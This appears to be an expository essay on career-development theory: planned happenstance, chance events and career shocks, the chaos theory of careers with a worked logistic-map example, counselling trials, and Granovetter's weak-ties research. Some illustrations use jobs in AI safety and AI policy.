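Krumboltz, a professor of education and psychology at Stanford, extended these ideas into happenstance learning theory in 2009. The 1999 paper had mainly given advice to counsellors. The later theory also explains how people end up in their careers, through countless learning experiences, some planned and many unplanned. Ruth became interested in fraud through an accidental placement, and on this view a questionnaire at 22 could hardly have detected that interest.

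A counsellor who follows Parsons or Holland tries to help the client choose a suitable occupation. Krumboltz instead wanted counsellors to help clients learn to act in ways that would make their careers and lives more satisfying, a process that doesn't end in a single decision. He still saw a use for tests, but as prompts for learning. If Ruth scores as "investigative" on a questionnaire, the counsellor can suggest investigative activities for her to try. Krumboltz also held that counsellors should judge their success by what clients do outside the counselling room.

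Krumboltz saw indecision as sensible open-mindedness in an unpredictable world, whereas the matching tradition treats a client's failure to name an occupation as a problem for the counsellor to solve. University of St Andrews' *Planned Happenstance; or, not having a plan* quotes his view that what people should be when they grow up "need not and should not be planned in advance", but adds that he thought some plans were useful, especially short-term ones.

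In *Chance Events and Career Decidedness*, Hirschi and Valero (2015) surveyed 312 Swiss apprentices, whose average age was just under 18, near the end of their first year of training. The apprentices rated how far chance had influenced their choice of occupation, how clear they were about their careers, and how they felt about their work. The first two ratings were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.10, which was not statistically significant). Hirschi and Valero then used a statistical method to group apprentices with similar combinations of these two ratings.

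Two groups were clearly decided, one reporting more influence from chance than average and the other less. Their work engagement scores were nearly identical, at 5.31 and 5.29 on a scale from 0 to 6. A group of twenty undecided apprentices who reported average influence from chance scored only 3.58. Hirschi and Valero conclude that counsellors should keep helping people decide on a career and can discuss chance at the same time.

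The result counts against treating indecision as harmless, but there are reasons for caution. Seven apprentices were undecided and reported a lot of chance, roughly the condition Krumboltz recommended, and they were as engaged as anyone, though seven people are too few to support much of a conclusion. Hirschi and Valero also took all their measurements at one time, so a good apprenticeship may have made people decided, instead of the other way round. And their scale measures how well people know their own interests and abilities, which somebody can know well and still have no occupation in mind.

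### What counts as a chance event

A chance event is an unplanned event or meeting that changes a person's career. An event is unplanned if the person did not arrange that particular event and had no good reason to expect it. *Chance events in managers' careers* (Legrand, Naschberger and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar test, borrowed from Rice, that the event be "unpredictable and unplanned for". An event changes a person's career if the career would have gone differently without it.

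Pure luck is a narrower category than chance events, because it doesn't depend on anything the person did. It would be pure luck if a programme drew Ruth's name from a hat. Her two-week placement was a chance event, but what came of it depended partly on her, since another temp might have ignored the invoices.

An opportunity that a person sought is not a chance event, even if the outcome was uncertain. Someone who applies for an advertised job alongside a hundred other candidates may be lucky to get it, but she was aiming at that job. It is harder to classify cases where people seek a general kind of opportunity and get a particular one they could not have foreseen.

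Suppose a statistician goes to a conference to meet people who work on AI safety. Over coffee she meets a team leader whose only statistician resigned the day before, and a month later she has the job. She planned to meet people in the field and could expect to meet some, but she did not plan to meet this team leader or know that he had a vacancy. By the definition above, the meeting was a chance event, although going to the conference made it more likely.

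Small changes to the story alter the answer. If she had heard about the resignation and booked the meeting to ask about the post, she would have been seeking an opportunity. If she had booked the meeting to ask for general advice and he had surprised her with the vacancy, it would again have been chance. If he had been about to advertise the job on a website she checked every morning, and she would have applied and got it anyway, the meeting would not have changed her career.

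Planned happenstance is mostly about events like the conversation over coffee, which a person can make more likely but can't specify in advance. Two reasonable people could label such events differently, which matters when researchers ask people to count them.

### Career shocks

Management researchers study a related idea, the career shock. Akkermans and colleagues define it as a "disruptive and extraordinary event" that is caused at least partly by factors outside a person's control and makes her think deliberately about her career. Career shocks can be pleasant or unpleasant, and some are more predictable than others.

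Shocks differ from quieter chance events because they make people think deliberately about their careers. Someone may cover a colleague's project for a month, enjoy it, and find five years later that it has become her specialism. If she never stopped to think about it, this was a chance event but not a shock. A shock may also prompt a great deal of thought without leading to any change.

Akkermans and colleagues state that career shocks are chance events by definition, but some of their examples don't fit. One is an employee who learns months ahead that her employer will not extend her contract. She can't control the decision, and it may disrupt her career badly, but by the time the contract ends she has long expected it. It seems better to treat the two ideas as overlapping:

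| What happens | Chance event? | Career shock? |
|---|---|---|
| A firm collapses without warning, and an employee decides to retrain | Yes | Yes |
| A month of covering for a colleague slowly turns into a specialism | Yes | No |
| A contract ends after six months' notice, and the employee rethinks her career | No | Yes |
| An applicant gets an advertised job that she wanted | No | No |

Akkermans and colleagues use image theory, Lee Roy Beach's account of decision-making, to explain why a shock matters more than other news. According to the theory, people seldom weigh all their options. They have a picture of their values, their goals and their plan for achieving those goals, and they keep to the plan until something makes them seriously doubt it. A shock can create that doubt. Lee, Mitchell and colleagues described five routes to leaving a job, three of which begin with a shock.

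The direction of the effect is hard to predict from how unpleasant the event was. Seibert and colleagues found in 2013 that employees whose mentor suddenly left became more likely to pursue graduate education, whereas those who experienced a negative change in the organisation became less likely to do so. Akkermans and colleagues suggest that a shock's predictability and controllability both matter. An employee may foresee a lay-off without being able to prevent it, but notice and a good programme for finding new work may reduce the harm.

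Planned happenstance is advice about making good accidents more likely, but many shocks are events nobody would want to encourage, such as an illness or a bankruptcy. People can only prepare for these, for example by saving money or learning skills that other employers want.

### How often people report chance

Surveys have asked people about chance in their careers for decades, and most find that a majority report it. In 1996, Betsworth and Hansen asked older adults about "serendipitous" events in their careers, and around 60% reported some. Bright, Pryor and Harpham asked school and university students a similar question in 2005. In *The role of chance events* (2010), Hirschi studied Swiss adolescents moving from compulsory school to further education or training. Legrand and colleagues surveyed alumni of an elite French business school and compared the result with Kindsiko and Baruch's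 2019 result for PhD graduates.

| Study | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betsworth and Hansen | Older adults | Serendipitous events that influenced their careers | Around 60% |
| Bright, Pryor and Harpham | 772 school and university students | Chance events that significantly influenced their careers so far | About 70% |
| Hirschi | Swiss adolescents, in groups of 229 and 245 | A significant influence of chance on the move from school | A majority of both groups |
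| Kindsiko and Baruch | PhD graduates | A significant chance event that influenced their career | 30% |
| Legrand and colleagues | 682 French business-school alumni | A chance event that significantly influenced their career (yes or no) | 62% |

Students report as much chance as older adults, who have had decades longer to experience it. This is strange, because the figure should rise with age if both groups counted the same kind of event. The students were probably counting smaller events, or events that happened before they had careers.

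The gap between 30% and 62% is also large, and the wording of the questions doesn't obviously explain it, since Legrand and colleagues describe both in almost the same terms. The groups may have had different careers, or the researchers may have raised the subject differently.

None of these percentages measures how much chance matters compared with planning. A manager who answers "yes" to the French question may have planned nine career decisions and made only the tenth by chance. Mt. SAC's *Happenstance*, a worksheet from a Californian college, repeats a claim from a book by Krumboltz and Levin that unplanned events "more often determine life and career choices" than careful planning does. A survey would have to compare the two influences to support that claim.

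### How wording and hindsight move the figure

Some questionnaires define "chance" so broadly that almost anyone could report it. Hirschi and Valero took nine items from Bright, Pryor and Harpham's study, four of which mention something unintended or unexpected, such as an injury or exposure to an unfamiliar kind of work. Others include encouragement from other people and previous work or volunteering. An apprentice who chose a summer job, liked it and was encouraged by her teacher could score quite high for "chance" on these items, though nothing unexpected had happened to her.

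An article in CareerWise, a Canadian website for careers professionals, reports a study of university students in which the term "chance events" is used even more broadly. The chance events in the students' career choices included family characteristics, the city they lived in, the examination system and knowing oneself. A student doesn't choose her family or the examination system, but these are standing conditions that she could have taken into account in a plan.

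The number of prompts also affects the result. Suppose that each of nine kinds of event has influenced one person in ten, independently of the others (the figures are invented). A researcher who asks about all nine and counts anyone who says yes to at least one will get 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 61%, while one who asks about only one kind will get 10%. If people rate each item from "no influence" to "great influence", as the Swiss apprentices did, the result also depends on which ratings the researcher counts as a yes.

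Personality also affects how much chance people report. Hirschi and Valero cite earlier work in which people who thought that outside forces control their lives reported more of it. Hirschi found that adolescents' reports of chance were related to personality and social background, but not to how well they had prepared for their careers. Planning evidently did not make them less likely to experience chance events, or at least to notice them. Among the younger adolescents, whom he followed for a year, preparation and chance both predicted how satisfied they were with where they ended up. This is evidence that people need not choose between preparing and being open to chance.

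Most of the other studies rely on people's recollections, and hindsight can change how people judge an event. Of the 94 French alumni who classed their chance event as negative, 67 said it had been good for their careers. One man lost a prestigious finance job in London during the financial crisis and reluctantly took a lesser post in Aix-en-Provence. The new firm's senior managers noticed him, and he eventually ran a workforce of 75. If the survey had reached him in his first month in Aix, he would probably have classified the dismissal differently.

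The French alumni who reported a chance event held more senior posts than those who didn't, and felt more successful. They did not earn more, and they reported more burnout. Some respondents gave an unexpected promotion as the result of their event, so the question partly selects people who had risen, and the difference in seniority doesn't show that chance promoted them. People whose careers changed direction more often also have more events to remember. Only about a third of the alumni replied to the survey, and those with a good story may have been more willing to reply. The difference between men and women is also unclear. Legrand and colleagues write that women were more likely to report a chance event, but by their own counts 66% of the men and 58% of the women did.

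Interviews are better for showing how chance affects a career than how common it is. Peake and McDowall (2012), in *Chaotic careers*, interviewed seven people who had been through a major mid-career change. None had begun work with a clearly defined plan. One had left opera marketing for occupational therapy after an unplanned pregnancy took her off what she called a treadmill. But Peake and McDowall selected people who had been through such a change, so the interviews are weak evidence about whether people with steadier careers began with a plan.

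The safest conclusion is that many people can name an unplanned event they believe changed their careers. The percentage depends heavily on how they interpret the question.

### Can people learn the skills?

Even if chance is common, training may not help people use it. In 2014, Kim and colleagues published the Planned Happenstance Career Inventory, a questionnaire on which Korean university students rated themselves on the five skills of curiosity, persistence, flexibility, optimism and risk-taking. Rhee and colleagues used the five skills in a 2016 study of vocational identity, which is roughly how far students have explored lines of work and committed to one.

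Both studies measured what students thought about themselves and their futures, not the jobs they got. A high score could mean that a student handles chance well, or just that she is confident and outgoing. The protean scales have the same weakness.

The advice to teach these skills goes further than this evidence supports. Ai (2022), in *Plan for the Unplanned*, recommends that university careers staff create chance events for students, for instance through campus events, volunteering and visits from senior professionals. These are sensible suggestions, but Ai gives no results from students who took part. *The uncertain story of career development* (2016) refers to studies of counselling based on the chaos theory of careers, which followed clients afterwards and often found superior results. Those studies don't show that teaching these five skills works, because they tested a different approach.

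A convincing trial would randomly assign people to training in the five skills or to ordinary job-search help, then compare their jobs a year or two later. It would need to record how many applications each person made, because the training might work simply by getting people to apply more. Counting jobs fits Krumboltz's view that counselling succeeds or fails by what happens outside the counselling room. Until such a trial supports the training, the case for it rests mainly on the plausible idea that people who try more things meet more opportunities.

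### The case for a longer plan

80,000 Hours' *How useful are longer-term career plans?* argues for planning ahead mainly because a person who tries many things may still never acquire what a particular job requires. The organisation advises people who want their work to do as much good as possible, and it thinks the best opportunities usually require specialised career capital, meaning skills, contacts, reputation and resources that help a person in later jobs. This capital can take years to build. The problems the organisation considers most important are also unusual, so people are unlikely to pick up the relevant knowledge and connections by accident.

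Specialised jobs are hard for drifters to reach. Suppose a job in AI policy requires a grasp of machine learning, experience in government and contacts in the field, and that someone without a plan has a one in five chance of acquiring each. If the three are independent, her chance of acquiring all of them is 1/5 × 1/5 × 1/5, or 1 in 125. The odds are somewhat better in reality, because experience in government makes it easier to make contacts there, but they still fall quickly with each extra requirement.

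80,000 Hours also argues that a plan helps people see easy ways to improve their next step, such as choosing the one of two similar jobs that teaches something they will need. It adds that planning matters even more in fields where most of the impact comes from people near the top, because getting there takes years of practice. In academia, time spent elsewhere early on can count against an applicant. Someone who just wants a fairly good job has less need to plan and can collect skills that many employers value.

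These arguments rest on reasoning and the organisation's experience of advising people, not on a comparison of planners with non-planners. They get some unexpected support from Betsworth and Hansen, who, in Ai's account, argued that being in the right place at the right time helps only people who already have the required qualifications. If that is right, preparation partly determines which accidents a person can use, as with the statistician at the conference, who got the job because of her profession.

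80,000 Hours concedes much of the case against detailed long-term planning. Most of the people it knows who now have a large impact would not have predicted their current kind of work ten years earlier. People's preferences and the world's most pressing problems both change, and someone with a detailed plan may miss a great opportunity that doesn't fit it. Jobs within one path can differ more than paths differ on average, and nobody can tell in advance which good jobs will be open. 80,000 Hours therefore spends more of its advising time on next steps than on long-term options, and often tells people who overanalyse to send off more applications. It also says that in its early articles it may have put too much emphasis on not worrying about long-term plans.

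After so many concessions, the dispute with Krumboltz is fairly narrow. Both sides reject fixed plans that end in a named job, and both want people to try things and watch for openings. They disagree about whether people need a direction when choosing what to try. Krumboltz was content for people to follow a variety of interests and see what came up, while 80,000 Hours wants them to have some hypotheses about which problem to work on and in what kind of role, and to choose experiments that test them.

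One of Peake and McDowall's interviewees said that when she left university she had no idea her present job existed. She couldn't have planned for that specific job, but she could have planned to work in a broad area and found the job from there. This makes a broad plan more attractive in a young field such as AI safety, where employers may create jobs that no student could have aimed at.

80,000 Hours also thinks that long-term plans matter less for people under about 28, who are still learning what suits them, and for people over about 35 with a lot of career capital, who can look out for good ways to use it. Many experienced entrants, the professionals who move into AI safety after years in another field, belong to the older group. But how much they need a long-term plan depends on how well their existing skills transfer. A manager may be able to start almost at once, whereas a lawyer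 who wants to do technical research will have to spend years building new skills, so a long-term plan is as useful to her at 45 as it would have been at 25.

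## The chaos theory of careers

The chaos theory of careers questions whether careers are predictable enough to plan several years ahead. Planned happenstance advises people how to respond to chance events, while the chaos theory also tries to explain why a small event can redirect a career. The Australian psychologists Robert Pryor and Jim Bright first published the theory in 2003, though Gibb's *Exploring career chaos* (1998) had already described career development as a chaotic field with an underlying order. Pryor and Bright developed the theory's central concept, the attractor, in *Applying chaos theory to careers* (2007), and gave a full account in a book in 2011. Careers services still use the theory, and the New Zealand government updated Tahatū Career Navigator's *Chaos theory of careers*, a guide for practitioners, in November 2025.

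Pryor and Bright objected that Holland's matching and Super's life stages both assume fairly stable people in a fairly stable world, and treat chance as a failure of planning. In *The Chaos Theory of Careers*, Bright and Pryor (2019) quote Super's claim that "given sufficient knowledge, there is no such thing as chance". Super argued in 1957 that even a brick falling on someone's head is predictable, because the number of such accidents in a population is known. That is reasonable for populations, but the number of accidents doesn't predict whether a particular person will be hit.

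### The theory's working concepts

A career is complex in Pryor and Bright's sense because the many things that influence it, including parents, health, interests, geography and the economy, also influence one another. With enough influences, nobody can calculate their combined effect, and people experience the result as chance.

Nonlinearity means that the effects do not simply add up. Bright and Pryor (2005) give the example of a song that sells well, gets more radio airtime and so sells even better, until listeners tire of it. Careers can have similar feedback. A successful project may lead to a more important one, which then attracts better offers.

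In chaos theory, "nonlinear" describes how causes combine, so even a steady climb to the top can be nonlinear if each promotion makes the next one easier to get. In everyday use, people often call a career nonlinear because it goes sideways or backwards instead of up a ladder.

In a system sensitive to its starting conditions, a small early difference can have a large effect later. Bright and Pryor describe a young engineer who takes one sick day in two years. That day, his firm holds an urgent meeting, picks a team for an overseas project from the people in the room, and later promotes the whole team ahead of him. One of the two also recalls annoying his Spanish teacher at 14. The teacher told him he couldn't behave like that "when" he went to university. He had never thought he could get in, and he believes the word "if" would have had little impact. But people remember a remark like this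 because something important followed it, and they forget the thousands that changed nothing.

A complex system can produce patterns that can't be found in its parts, such as when a team of champions plays badly together. In a career, a pattern may become visible only after several jobs. Pryor and Bright think counsellors can help clients recognise such patterns but generally can't predict them. A career can also reorganise suddenly, which the theory calls a phase shift. For example, an employee who has sat through many pointless meetings may resign when asked to attend one more.

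### Four attractors

Pryor and Bright use "attractor" for the constraints that draw a system's behaviour in a particular direction, and they distinguish four kinds: point, pendulum, torus and strange. The table's examples of the first three follow theirs, but the example of a strange attractor is invented.

| Attractor | How the system moves | A career that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Point | Towards a single end state | An employee who works only towards her next promotion |
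| Pendulum | Back and forth between two extremes | A student who wants to study psychology, whose family wants medicine, and who keeps changing his mind |
| Torus | Through a complicated routine that repeats | A grower who plants, tends, harvests and sells indoor plants all year round |
| Strange | In a recognisable pattern that never repeats exactly | A teacher who moves to a museum, a software firm and then a charity, and in each job ends up explaining hard things to beginners |

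Pryor and Bright regard the point, pendulum and torus attractors as closed systems, which nothing from outside can affect. They think people impose these patterns on their careers to make an unpredictable world feel manageable. Outside events can still disrupt those careers. The strange attractor describes an open system, which Pryor and Bright consider closer to how people live.

A counsellor can respond differently to each attractor. A client fixed on one goal can check whether it is worth having and prepare for losing it. A client who swings between two options may find a third. In *Probabilities and Possibilities*, Pryor, Amundson and Bright suggest that someone torn between engineering and medicine could look at designing medical technology. Clients with a torus pattern are the hardest to help, because their work seems varied to them even though they feel stuck. The counsellor aims to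 help clients have enough stability to function and enough openness to notice when something has changed.

### Chaos in one line of arithmetic

In mathematics, a chaotic system follows a fixed rule, stays within limits, and never settles into a repeating cycle. It is also sensitive to its starting point, so two almost identical starts soon lead to very different values. One of the simplest examples repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x). Starting from 0.400, the first step gives 4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.96, and the second gives 4 × 0.96 × 0.04 = 0.1536. The table compares this sequence with one that starts from 0.401.

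| Step | Starting from 0.400 | Starting from 0.401 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.401 |
| 1 | 0.960 | 0.961 |
| 2 | 0.154 | 0.151 |
| 3 | 0.520 | 0.512 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.006 | 0.002 |
| 6 | 0.025 | 0.009 |
| 7 | 0.099 | 0.036 |
| 8 | 0.358 | 0.137 |
| 9 | 0.919 | 0.474 |

For six steps the sequences stay within 0.02 of each other. Three steps later, one is at about 0.92 and the other at about 0.47.

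Trigonometry explains why. Any x between 0 and 1 equals sin²θ for some angle θ. Then 4x(1 − x) = 4 sin²θ cos²θ = sin²(2θ), so each step doubles the angle. The angles for 0.400 and 0.401 are about 0.06 degrees apart. Nine doublings multiply that difference by 512, to about 30 degrees.

Measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten steps, because the error roughly doubles at each step and ten doublings multiply it by about 1,000. Long-run averages are much easier to predict, since almost every starting point gives values above 0.5 about half the time. Pryor and colleagues similarly note that the weather has regular seasons but cannot be forecast precisely more than about a week ahead.

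The rule is deterministic, so anyone who starts from exactly 0.400 will get the same sequence every time. Radioactive decay, by contrast, is random, and two identical atoms can decay at quite different times. The rule is also simple, with one variable and a single line, yet it is far harder to predict than a mechanical watch, which has far more parts.

Pryor and Bright tend not to separate chaos from complexity and randomness. Pryor and colleagues attribute the apparent randomness of chaotic systems to their complexity, although repeatedly applying 4x(1 − x) gives unpredictable results without being complex. To illustrate a chaotic system, Bright and Pryor imagine someone standing on a treadmill that changes speed at random and dropping a ping-pong ball in a room full of puppies and electric fans, with a gale blowing through the window. The ball's path is hard to predict, but the example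 includes real randomness (the treadmill) and many interacting influences, neither of which makes a system chaotic.

Nonlinearity isn't enough for chaos either. With a multiplier of 2 instead of 4, sequences from 0.400 and 0.401 both reach 0.500 within three steps and stay there, which makes 0.5 a point attractor. With 3.2, they eventually alternate between about 0.51 and 0.80, much like a pendulum. All three versions of the rule are nonlinear and feed each result into the next step, but the multiplier determines whether a small difference grows or disappears.

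### Are careers chaotic in this sense?

Showing that careers are mathematically chaotic would require either a rule that turns one state of a career into the next or a record long and precise enough to test whether similar states diverge. Meteorologists have equations for the atmosphere and enormous numbers of measurements. Nobody has proposed such a rule for careers, and it isn't clear what variable it would use. Monthly salary can be measured, but forty years of work would give only 480 values, and recessions and changes of government would affect many of them. It would be hard to tell chaos from luck in a series that short and noisy.

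Pryor and Bright also change the meaning of the attractor terms when they apply them to careers. *Attractors*, a university handout, defines a point attractor as a single point that all trajectories approach, and gives the example of a pendulum slowing to rest. A career goal can motivate people strongly without their careers converging on it, as with the many doctoral students who aim to become professors and never do. Bright and Pryor also compare the torus attractor to engine cylinders that fire in an exactly repeating sequence. Mathematicians would call that a periodic attractor, and usually reserve "torus" for a combination of rhythms that never exactly repeats.

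The difference between open and closed systems causes a bigger problem. The rule 4x(1 − x) is chaotic even though it is a closed system, with nothing entering from outside. But Bright and Pryor's strange attractor describes an open system, and many of their examples depend on outside events, such as a car accident. Those events would make a career unpredictable even if the person's behaviour were regular. Pryor and Bright could reply that the accident belongs to a larger system that includes the road and the other driver. That may be true, but the system would soon include most of society, and a counsellor could say very little about how it works.

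It's not clear how literally Pryor and Bright mean the theory. In 2005 they followed the psychologist Marshall Duke, who had expected chaos theory to enter psychology through analogy and metaphor, and they offered the ping-pong ball as an analogy of this kind. Their article's abstract calls chaos theory a "more appropriate description" of career behaviour. In 2019, however, they wrote that humans are dynamical systems, and repeated an earlier remark that they had wanted a theory consistent with how the whole universe works. Times Higher Education's *Introducing the Chaos Theory of Careers and how it can help students* (2025) says that they "borrow heavily from the language" of mathematical chaos, which seems fair. Since they give no rule for careers, the theory is best read as a description meant to guide counselling.

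Bright and Pryor's description is hard to contradict because they say that small changes can have large effects and that large changes can have little or none. The engineer's missed meeting fits the theory because he lost a promotion over it, but it would also have fitted if his firm had promoted him anyway.

Much of the evidence Bright and Pryor cite has the same weakness. In 1994 Morrison found that people with similar Holland types went on to have different careers that their types hadn't predicted. But people of the same type can differ in wealth, health and ability, so their careers would probably diverge with or without chaos. Bright and Pryor also point out that even combined assessments rarely have a correlation with later outcomes above 0.4 to 0.5. A correlation of 0.5 accounts for 0.5² = 25% of the variation, and they attribute the remaining 75% to complexity. Poor measurement,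 missing information and luck could explain it equally well.

Planned happenstance also predicts that most people will report chance events in surveys, so such reports don't settle whether the chaos theory is right. In *How do chance and uncertainty influence the career development of adults?*, a thesis that Bright and Pryor supervised, Torpy (2017) suggests that some people don't notice chance events in their own careers, so surveys may undercount them. This is possible, but it means that even people who report no chance events needn't count as evidence against the chaos theory.

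The theory makes some practical claims that could turn out to be false. If chaos-based counselling helped clients no more than matching them to occupations, the theory would lose much of its appeal as a guide for counsellors. It would also be hard to defend if forecasts made at age 20 were as accurate for people's careers at 50 as for their careers at 22.

### Trials of chaos-based counselling

The best evidence for the theory comes from *Finding order and direction from chaos* (McKay, Bright and Pryor, 2005). Sixty university students who had gone to a careers service for advice were randomly assigned to chaos-based counselling, traditional trait matching or a waiting list. The researchers measured satisfaction, confidence, career exploration and irrational beliefs about careers before counselling, just after it and a month later. Both kinds of counselling helped. According to Bright and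 Pryor, the chaos approach did as well as or better than matching and the waiting list on every measure. A month later, students still rated the chaos approach well, but ratings of trait matching had declined.

Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence than a survey, and the comparison with trait matching helps rule out the possibility that any friendly conversation with a counsellor would have worked. But the trial was small, with sixty students in three groups. If the groups were equal, a simple comparison of two groups of twenty would reliably detect only a difference of at least about 0.9 standard deviations, which is very large for counselling. A result of "no difference" therefore doesn't show that two approaches work equally well. Two of the three researchers also founded the theory.

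The choice of outcomes may also favour chaos-based counselling. Pryor and colleagues report that it gave students a more realistic outlook on careers. If a questionnaire treats belief in one perfect occupation as irrational, counselling that explicitly argues against that belief has an advantage. Students may have learned to reject that belief without getting better at finding work, and the outcomes Bright and Pryor list do not include getting a job.

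Pryor and colleagues also cite a 2005 study by Davey, Bright, Pryor and Levin, in which a video about the theory made undergraduates' thinking about careers more realistic. Researchers associated with the theory ran this study, as they did the McKay trial.

An independent test in Turkey was less encouraging. Özaydın and Siyez (2023), in *Kaos Yaklaşımına Dayalı Kariyer Gelişimini Destekleme Programı*, randomly assigned eight counselling students to a chaos-based programme of five online sessions, each planned to last 75 minutes, and eight to a control group. They found no significant effect on confidence in making career decisions, expectations about work or career distress, either just after the programme or a month later.

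The students still rated every session close to the maximum, and those in a discussion group afterwards said the programme had helped them notice chance events or feel more hopeful. The students' average confidence score rose from 94.0 to 99.8 and then fell to 95.5 after a month, while the control group's fell from 93.9 to 88.4 and then rose to 93.3. The gap between the groups shrank from about 11 points to about 2 within a month, which doesn't support the McKay trial's finding of lasting benefits. However, with only eight people in each group, the study could easily have missed a useful effect, so it doesn't show that the programme fails.

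Özaydın and Siyez found only two earlier applied studies of the chaos approach, the McKay trial and a 2009 study by Bright and colleagues of how chance events affect careers and how much control people have over them. Researchers who test careers programmes seem to prefer other theories. *A systematic review on career interventions for high school students* covers 25 articles and doesn't list the chaos theory among the frameworks they use. Twelve of the articles use career construction theory.

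A better trial would also check whether people find work. *Effects of a future work self writing intervention on ruminative career exploration* reports a trial that did this, though its programme was unrelated to chaos theory. Final-year students who wrote about their future working selves in four sessions spent less time brooding over their careers than students in an active control group or on a waiting list. Three months later, the researchers found no evidence that the programme had improved the students' employment.

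### Small experiments and survivable failure

Pryor and Bright's practical advice is more convincing than their mathematics. They recommend trial and error and small experiments over a single career plan. Since they think some failure is almost inevitable, they want people to make it less likely, survive it when it happens and learn from it. They also want people to get better at planning, which includes knowing when to revise, pause, abandon or revive a plan.

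One exercise from Pryor and colleagues, "Wotif", prepares students for surprises. Each student names a career goal and considers what might affect it, such as getting better grades than expected. They then plan alternatives in case the original goal becomes impossible.

Small experiments can be worthwhile. Suppose an accountant is thinking of leaving her firm to work on AI policy. She thinks there is a 30% chance the work will suit her, and expects to lose £40,000 if she resigns and it doesn't. Resigning now has an expected loss of 0.7 × £40,000 = £28,000. She could instead take a month's unpaid leave, costing her £4,000, to help a policy organisation with a project. If this trial would reveal a bad match four times out of five, her expected loss falls to £4,000 + 0.7 × 0.2 × £40,000 = £9,600 (ignoring the possibility that a bad month wrongly puts her off).

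This calculation doesn't depend on chaos. The accountant only has to be unsure whether the work would suit her, and the month has to resemble the job closely enough for her to learn from it. If careers were chaotic in the strict sense, small experiments would be less useful. Small differences between the month and the real job, such as a different manager or an unusually interesting project, could matter enormously after a few years. The month would still be a reasonable guide to her first few months in the job, but a poor guide to her fifth year.

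Sensitivity also means that a small experiment can carry a large risk. The engineer lost a promotion by staying home for one day. The accountant should therefore limit the possible damage directly, for example by getting her firm to agree in writing that she can return and deciding in advance how much of her savings she is willing to spend.

The reason careers are unpredictable matters more when people decide how much information to gather. If the accountant merely lacks information, she can keep learning about AI policy until she can make a good long-term choice. If luck decides most careers, she can learn the odds from research but not her own result. If careers are chaotic, research will help her with the next step and much less with later ones. Nobody has measured how quickly career forecasts lose accuracy, so she can't know which case is closest to the truth. In all three, it makes sense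 for her to investigate the next move carefully and leave later ones open.

Some career changes require a long commitment that small experiments can't replace. A lawyer who wants to do technical AI research, for example, needs years of training. But she can divide that training into stages, starting with a weekend course and then a modest project, and decide before each stage what result would make her stop.

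## How network ties bring job opportunities

The statistician who met a team leader over coffee learned by chance of a vacancy on the leader's team, but the team already knew about it. Much of what people call luck in careers works this way. Someone already knows about a job, and whether the news reaches a particular person depends on her contacts, known as "knowing whom" in boundaryless career theory. The advice from planned happenstance theory is to talk to more strangers, and research on social networks helps identify which strangers are likely to know something new.

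People often get jobs without looking for them. According to the San Francisco Fed's *Majority of Hires Never Report Looking for a Job* (2015), most Americans who switched employers had never reported searching, though some may have searched without reporting it. Liberty Street Economics' *How Do People Find Jobs?* (2017) pooled three yearly surveys, each covering the previous four weeks. Employed people who weren't looking received about a quarter of all job offers and more than half of the unsolicited ones. The unemployed sent 40% of the applications but received about 16% of the offers, although the surveys included only 165 unemployed people.

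Recruiters seek out people with good records, so unsolicited job offers aren't all luck. McDonald (2005), in *Patterns of Informal Job Matching across the Life Course*, found that people hired without searching fall into different groups. Some are getting their first jobs, often while still at school, some are mid-career women with little work experience, and an "elite" group consists mostly of very experienced men. McDonald and Elder (2006), in *When Does Social Capital Matter?*, found that getting a job without searching was associated with significant advantages over formal search, but this may be because employers approach people who would have done well anyway.

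### Why acquaintances have news

In *The Strength of Weak Ties*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1973) explained why useful news so often comes from people we hardly know. He defined the strength of a tie by the time two people spend together, the emotional intensity of the relationship, how much they confide in each other and what they do for each other. Close friends are strong ties, and acquaintances are weak ones.

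Granovetter's argument starts from the fact that close friends tend to share friends. If Ana is close to both Ben and Cat, Ben and Cat will probably meet, because each spends a lot of time with her. They will probably get on, because people resemble their close friends, and it would be awkward for either to dislike a good friend of Ana's. So it should be rare for one person to have strong ties to two people who don't know each other. Granovetter cites an analysis of 651 maps of friendships, in which this pattern was less common than chance would predict in 90% of the maps.

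To see what follows, he exaggerates and supposes that the pattern never occurs. Here are two groups of four, with lines for strong ties and dots for a weak one:

```
Ben ---- Ana . . . . . . Eva ---- Fay
 |  \  /  |               |  \  /  |
 |  /  \  |               |  /  \  |
Cat ---- Dev             Gus ---- Hal
```

Suppose Ana's group of four works in bank security and Eva's group of four works at an AI safety organisation, where Hal's team has a vacancy. Hal tells his three friends, Eva mentions it to Ana, and Ana tells the rest of her group. The tie between Ana and Eva is a bridge, meaning the only route between two parts of a network. With the bridge, news can travel between all 28 pairs of people, but without it, only between the 12 pairs within the groups (6 in each). If Ben and Cat fell out instead, news could still travel between every pair, because both could hear it from Ana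 or Dev.

Under Granovetter's assumption, every bridge is a weak tie. If Ana and Eva were close friends, then Ben, who is also close to Ana, would know Eva too, and news could reach the bank through him, so the tie between Ana and Eva would not be a bridge. Many weak ties aren't bridges either, and an acquaintance who already knows all of Ana's friends will seldom tell her anything new. In large networks there is usually another route, but it may be too long for news to get through, so a tie that provides a shortcut is almost as useful as a bridge.

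Ronald Burt, another American sociologist, moved the emphasis from the weakness of the tie to the gap it crosses. His book *Structural Holes* (1992) is named after his term for a gap between groups whose members have little contact with each other. Contacts who know each other are partly redundant because they tend to have the same news. In its simplest form, his measure of a network's "effective size" is n − 2t/n, where n is the number of a person's contacts and t is the number of ties among them.

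Ben has three contacts, who all know one another, so his network has an effective size of 3 − 6/3 = 1. Ana has four contacts with three ties among them, so hers is 4 − 6/4 = 2.5. If she also met Fay, who knows Eva, her effective size would rise to 5 − 8/5 = 3.4. If she instead met someone from a third group whom none of her contacts knew, it would rise to 5 − 6/5 = 3.8. The first introduction to a new group is usually worth more than the second.

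Burt also pointed out that a person who spans a hole controls what crosses it. For example, Ana might want the job at Hal's organisation herself and not tell Ben about it.

### What the early surveys showed

Granovetter tested the idea on professional, technical and managerial workers in a Boston suburb who had recently changed jobs. He asked those who had heard of their new job through a contact how often they had been seeing that person. Of the 54 who answered, 16.7% had seen the contact at least twice a week, 55.6% less than twice a week but more than once a year, and 27.8% once a year or less. Many of the contacts were former workmates, employers or college friends, and chance meetings or mutual friends had often revived the connection. Granovetter thought it remarkable that people got crucial information from someone whose existence they had forgotten.

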